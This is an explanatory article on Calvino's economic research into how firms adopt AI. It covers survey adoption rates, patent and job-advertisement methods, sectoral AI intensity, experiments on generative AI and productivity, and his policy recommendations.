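Some of the variation may arise because "AI" covers quite different tools. *Decoding AI*, a 2026 article by Calvino and Fontanelli, distinguishes seven of these tools and shows which parts of the business French firms used them for in 2020 and 2022. About 6% of firms used any AI.

| AI technology | Main business functions |
|---|---|
| Machine learning for data analysis | Broad use across functions |
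| Text mining | Broad use across functions |
| Automation and decision support | Broad use across functions |
| Language generation | Commercial activities |
| Image recognition | Production, research and development |
| Autonomous movement | Production, logistics |

The seventh, speech recognition, falls between the general and the specialised tools. The first three were the most widely used, and firms with other AI technologies often had them too. Calvino and Fontanelli therefore think only part of AI behaves like a general-purpose technology, one that spreads across most sectors, keeps improving and prompts further innovation.

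Large firms were much more likely than small ones to use AI that handles numbers, images or structured data, but size made little or no difference to the use of text mining, speech recognition and language generation. This might suggest that generative AI, which works largely with language, would spread more evenly across firms of different sizes.

### AI use since 2023

AI use has since grown quickly. According to the OECD (2026), 20.2% of firms in member countries with available data used AI in 2025, up from 14.2% in 2024 and 8.7% in 2023. The rate was above 35% in Denmark, Finland and Sweden. The OECD thinks general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot may have contributed to the growth. The ICT sector still had the highest rate, at 57.3%, but use grew fastest in sectors that had been behind. It rose by 62.5% in a year in accommodation and food services and by 59.1% in construction.

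According to the International Council for Small Business's *SME AI adoption gap widens*, AI use rose between 2023 and 2025 from 7% to 17.5% among small firms and from 30.4% to 52.1% among large ones. Large firms were over four times as likely as small ones to use AI in 2023 and about three times as likely in 2025, but the gap grew from about 23 percentage points to 35.

*Firm Data on AI*, an international survey of executives, gives a much higher figure, 69%. Surveys of this kind can over-represent large firms, but that can't fully explain the gap, because 69% is well above the OECD's rate even for large firms. The countries covered and the definition of use probably matter as well. An executive may count any employee who uses a chatbot at work, whereas in the official surveys an IT manager, or the owner of a small firm, answers questions about specific technologies that the firm uses.

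French data show how much the wording of a survey question can matter. In the survey for 2018, 11% of firms said they used AI, which the questionnaire described broadly as technology for cognitive tasks that people traditionally do. The surveys for 2020 and 2022 asked about specific AI technologies and put the rate at about 6%. It is unlikely that nearly half of the users gave up AI in between, so the change in the question probably explains most of the fall.

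## Patents, job advertisements and experiments, and his views on policy

Survey wording matters less when researchers look for signs of AI in documents that firms produce for other reasons. A company that patents a speech-recognition method or advertises for a machine-learning engineer leaves a public record of its AI work, even if no statistical office surveys it. Calvino's teams have used such records to find AI firms in the United Kingdom, measure the demand for AI skills and rank industries.

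### Finding AI firms in the United Kingdom

In *Identifying and characterising AI adopters* (2022), Calvino, Samek, Squicciarini and C. Morris combined intellectual property records, company websites, online job advertisements and company accounts for the first time. They sorted British firms roughly as follows:

1. Firms with AI-related intellectual property, such as patents, are AI innovators.
2. Firms without it that use AI-related keywords on their websites have AI as their core business.
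3. Firms in neither group that advertise online for AI staff are other AI employers.

A firm with an AI patent, a website full of AI keywords and a vacancy for an AI engineer therefore counts once, as an innovator. The company accounts add each firm's industry, size and finances. The last column of this table is an inference from how the sources work, not a result of the study:

| Type of firm | Industries in 2019 | Firms the source probably misses |
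|---|---|---|
| AI innovators | Concentrated in ICT | Those that keep their methods secret or don't patent their software |
| AI core business | Concentrated in ICT | Those that use AI internally and don't advertise it |
| Other AI employers | More widespread | Those that retrain their own staff or recruit through personal contacts |

A firm that buys a finished AI product and never mentions it would not appear in any of the three sources. In the 2018 French survey, buyers outnumbered developers by about three to one, so the British method probably identifies a technically strong minority. It may also include some firms that mention AI on their websites mainly as marketing.

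Many of the adopters were in ICT and professional services, and many were in the south of the country, particularly around London. They tended to be larger than other firms and highly productive, and the young ones hired AI workers more intensively. The official surveys also link AI to size and productivity. Agreement between such different methods makes the pattern more credible, but it doesn't show whether AI made these firms productive.

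The three types differ enough that Calvino (2026) concluded that "there is no such thing as a typical AI adopter" in *AI, human capital and productivity*, a talk at Luiss University in Rome.

### AI skills in job advertisements

Job advertisements can also show what employers want from AI staff. Borgonovi, Calvino, Criscuolo and colleagues examined online vacancies from 2019 to 2022 in *Emerging trends in AI skill demand across 14 OECD countries* (2023). They counted a vacancy as AI-related if it asked for at least one skill specific to AI or at least two generic AI skills, according to VoxEU's *Tracking skills behind AI boom*. The stricter rule for generic skills presumably excludes advertisements that mention a fashionable term in passing.

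Demand for AI skills grew rapidly, but AI vacancies were still less than 1% of all job postings. Most of these vacancies were in ICT and professional services, and employers most often wanted machine learning skills.

Borgonovi and colleagues also compared the ten US firms in each industry that posted the most AI vacancies with other US AI employers. The top ten more often advertised for people who combined technical expertise with leadership, innovation and problem-solving. Calvino uses this result to argue that firms need more than technical skills to use AI well. The result is suggestive, but employers may not hire the kind of person they advertise for.

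The figure of less than 1% covers jobs that involve developing or working with AI systems. It is a poor measure of how many people use a chatbot at work, and nearly all the data predate ChatGPT.

### Ranking industries by AI intensity

Calvino, Dernis, Samek and A. Ughi combined vacancies and patents with two other measures in *A sectoral taxonomy of AI intensity* (2024). OECD's *How do different sectors engage with AI* (2025) describes the four dimensions:

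| Dimension | Measure |
|---|---|
| AI talent | Share of online vacancies related to AI |
| AI innovation | Share of patents related to AI |
| AI exposure | How far AI could affect the sector's tasks, allowing for barriers such as cost and regulation |
| AI use | Share of firms that use AI |

IT services, media and telecommunications rank high on all four, and scientific research and development also has high AI intensity. Food, textiles, wood and paper, and construction rank low. Construction firms might use AI to plan shifts or save materials, but much of their work is physical.

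Some industries score high on some measures and low on others. Pharmaceutical firms look for many AI specialists but patent little AI, perhaps because the specialists adapt existing applications. Computer and electronics manufacturers score well on talent, innovation and exposure, yet relatively few of them use AI. The OECD suggests they may find it hard to fit AI into their older automation systems.

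The ranking also differs from Calvino's 2018 ranking by digital intensity. Makers of transport equipment are highly digital, but they patent relatively little AI and their tasks are less exposed to it. Wood and paper manufacturing has medium-high digital intensity but low AI intensity. Governments therefore cannot assume that AI will spread fastest in every highly digital industry.

The new taxonomy has the same gaps as the patent and vacancy data it uses, so an industry that mostly buys its AI will look less AI-intensive on the two of its four measures based on that data.

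### Experiments with generative AI

Most of this evidence predates the boom in generative AI, and experiments offered a quicker way to study the new tools. Calvino, J. Reijerink and Samek reviewed more than 80 experiments in *The effects of generative AI on productivity, innovation and entrepreneurship* (2025). An earlier essay by Calvino and Criscuolo, in *Generative AI And Productivity* (2024), describes several of the first studies.

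Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare agents with and without it. The assistant raised issues resolved per hour by 14% on average and by 34% for novice and low-skilled agents, but hardly changed the performance of the most experienced.

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave professional writing tasks to 444 experienced, college-educated workers (Campigotto, 2026, *Innovation Economics #1*) and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. That half took roughly 40% less time and wrote better texts, and the weaker writers gained more.

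Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 management consultants. When tasks suited the AI system, consultants who used it completed about 12% more of them and worked about 25% faster. On one task that the researchers had designed so that the AI was likely to get it wrong, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it.

Calvino, Reijerink and Samek conclude that the gains depend on the user's experience and on how well the task fits what AI can do. How people use the tool and how far they trust it also matter, as the consultants' mistakes show. The OECD's *Unlocking productivity with generative AI* (2025) therefore recommends that workers learn to judge AI's output as well as operate the tools.

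In *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, Coupé and Wu (2025) combined the results of many studies and estimated an average gain of 17%. They also found some evidence that estimated gains are larger in experiments than in quasi-experiments, which compare groups that researchers did not assign at random.

The percentage gain on one task is also much larger than the resulting gain for the whole job. Suppose an employee spends eight hours of a 40-hour week writing, and ChatGPT cuts that time by 40%. The employee saves 3.2 hours, or 8% of the week. The firm benefits only if the employee uses those hours productively and the next person in the process can keep up.

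Short experiments on single tasks can't show whether that happens, whether workers lose skills, whether the firm reorganises, or whether its rivals adopt the same tool and compete away the extra profit. Calvino, Reijerink and Samek name the long-term effects on businesses as a gap in the research.

More recent evidence from outside the laboratory is consistent with smaller gains. *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (2026), a review by the ILO, the United Nations' labour agency, says workers report saving a few per cent of their working hours. The OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* says economists still find it hard to detect clear economy-wide gains in official statistics.

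### Is generative AI a general-purpose technology?

The gains could still become large if generative AI turns out to be a general-purpose technology like electricity or the steam engine. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* that many innovations raise productivity growth only until everyone has adopted them, whereas general-purpose technologies have long-lasting effects, as do inventions that improve the process of invention itself.

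In *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* (2025), Calvino, Haerle and Sarah Liu assessed generative AI against the three usual criteria for such a technology. The marketing trade publication PPC Land gives many of their figures in its article *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology*.

Calvino, Haerle and Liu found generative AI patents in more than 21 areas of application between 2000 and 2023. Software had by far the most, with 32,780, followed by life and medical sciences with 5,994 and business solutions with 5,473. They also cite an estimate that about 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models. These figures mostly describe potential, since few firms were using AI by 2023.

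**Continuous improvement.** The computing power used to train AI models grew 4.4-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, compared with 1.5-fold a year before 2010. Computing power measures inputs more than results, but test scores rose too. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, correctly answered 85% of the reading questions in PISA, the OECD's test for 15-year-olds, and did better than the average student. In mathematics it answered only 40% correctly, up from 35% for its predecessor. Models have since improved so much that this is now the easiest criterion to accept.

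To see whether generative AI prompts inventions in other fields, known as innovation spawning, Calvino, Haerle and Liu used patent citations, the references that a new patent makes to older ones. Later patents cited more than 80% of the generative AI patents from 2010 to 2020 within three years. The citing patents covered more fields than the patents they cited. Patents that cited generative AI patents published in 2018 came from 34 fields, including medical technology and transport.

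The citation evidence is the weakest of the three. A citation shows that two inventions are related, but the later one might have appeared without the earlier one. The 80% figure would also be more informative if compared with the rate for other digital patents of the same age. Patent counts also depend heavily on how AI is defined, and different methods can identify largely different sets of patents.

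Calvino, Haerle and Liu conclude that generative AI has "considerable potential" to qualify as a general-purpose technology. They expect any large gains to take time, as with earlier technologies of this kind, and to come especially through new inventions. Their assessment is more optimistic than that of *Decoding AI*, whose French data predate the spread of ChatGPT.

### Views on policy and risk

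Calvino's main policy concern is that AI may widen the gap between leading firms and the rest. In a 2023 VoxEU column, he and Fontanelli warned that this could happen if mainly large, productive firms adopt AI and it strengthens their advantages. They also mentioned risks to financial markets, equality and democratic values. They recommended a mix of policies, including help for firms to absorb new technology, access to credit, stronger competition, and better digital infrastructure and skills.

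In their 2024 essay, Calvino and Criscuolo consider whether generative AI might narrow these gaps. It seems to need fewer supporting investments than older AI, because anyone with an internet connection can use a chatbot. But they think users will still need critical thinking to know when the tool suits a task and whether its answer is right. They call this part of the essay "more speculative", though the consultants' experiment supports it.

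Calvino and Criscuolo separate the problems of firms that build generative AI from those of firms that use it. For developers, they discuss privacy and intellectual property, the energy needed to run large models, and the danger that a few companies will dominate the market. High fixed costs, an early start and exclusive data could protect those companies from new competitors. Firms may hesitate to use generative AI because of confidential data, unclear ownership of the output, and errors that are hard to detect. They also list disinformation, bias and surveillance among the risks to society. They consider regulation critical and support the OECD's principles for trustworthy AI.

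In the 2026 Luiss talk, Calvino grouped policies under four headings:

- **Innovation:** support public and private research and cultivate inclusive AI ecosystems.
- **Digital infrastructure:** strengthen firms' digital capabilities and help them share data and knowledge about AI.
- **Skills:** develop technical and other skills, improve management, and ensure fair transitions for workers.
- **Trustworthy governance:** make countries' rules compatible, lower barriers for new firms, and address problems with intellectual property and data sharing.

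Calvino presented the talk, like the column and the essay, as his personal views, but he adapted these headings from the OECD's *Fostering an inclusive digital transformation as AI spreads among firms* (2024). His own research most strongly supports the advice on skills, through the French study of ICT engineers. It offers little direct evidence on governance, which his surveys and patent data don't measure.

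Calvino takes no position on risks from highly advanced AI in the column, the essay, the talk or his Bluesky posts from February to November 2025, although the essay mentions "singularity and existential risks" as part of a wider debate.

### Objections to the advice

One difficulty with the advice is its breadth. *More than plug and play* (2026), a study from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, found that management skills for measuring performance seemed particularly important for AI adoption. Its results also suggest that different technologies require different organisational changes. A general programme to improve management might therefore do little for AI adoption. Calvino's recommendation leaves room for more specific training, but it doesn't specify which management skills should come first.

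Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of how much AI will add to growth poses a more serious challenge, though it was not a response to Calvino. If AI adds little, spreading it to more firms may not be worth much public money. Acemoglu estimated that within ten years AI would profitably affect tasks worth about 4.6% of the economy and reduce their cost by about 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives a gain in total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) of about 0.66% over the decade.

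The estimate of cost savings draws on the customer-support and writing experiments, so it reflects what AI could do in 2023. More capable models could raise both the savings and the number of tasks affected. The calculation also leaves out new discoveries. World Commerce Review's *Should AI stay or should AI go?* argues that AI can speed up research as well as the production of goods and services. Calvino, Haerle and Liu likewise expect much of the long-run gain to come from new inventions, but their patent citations can't show how large it will be.
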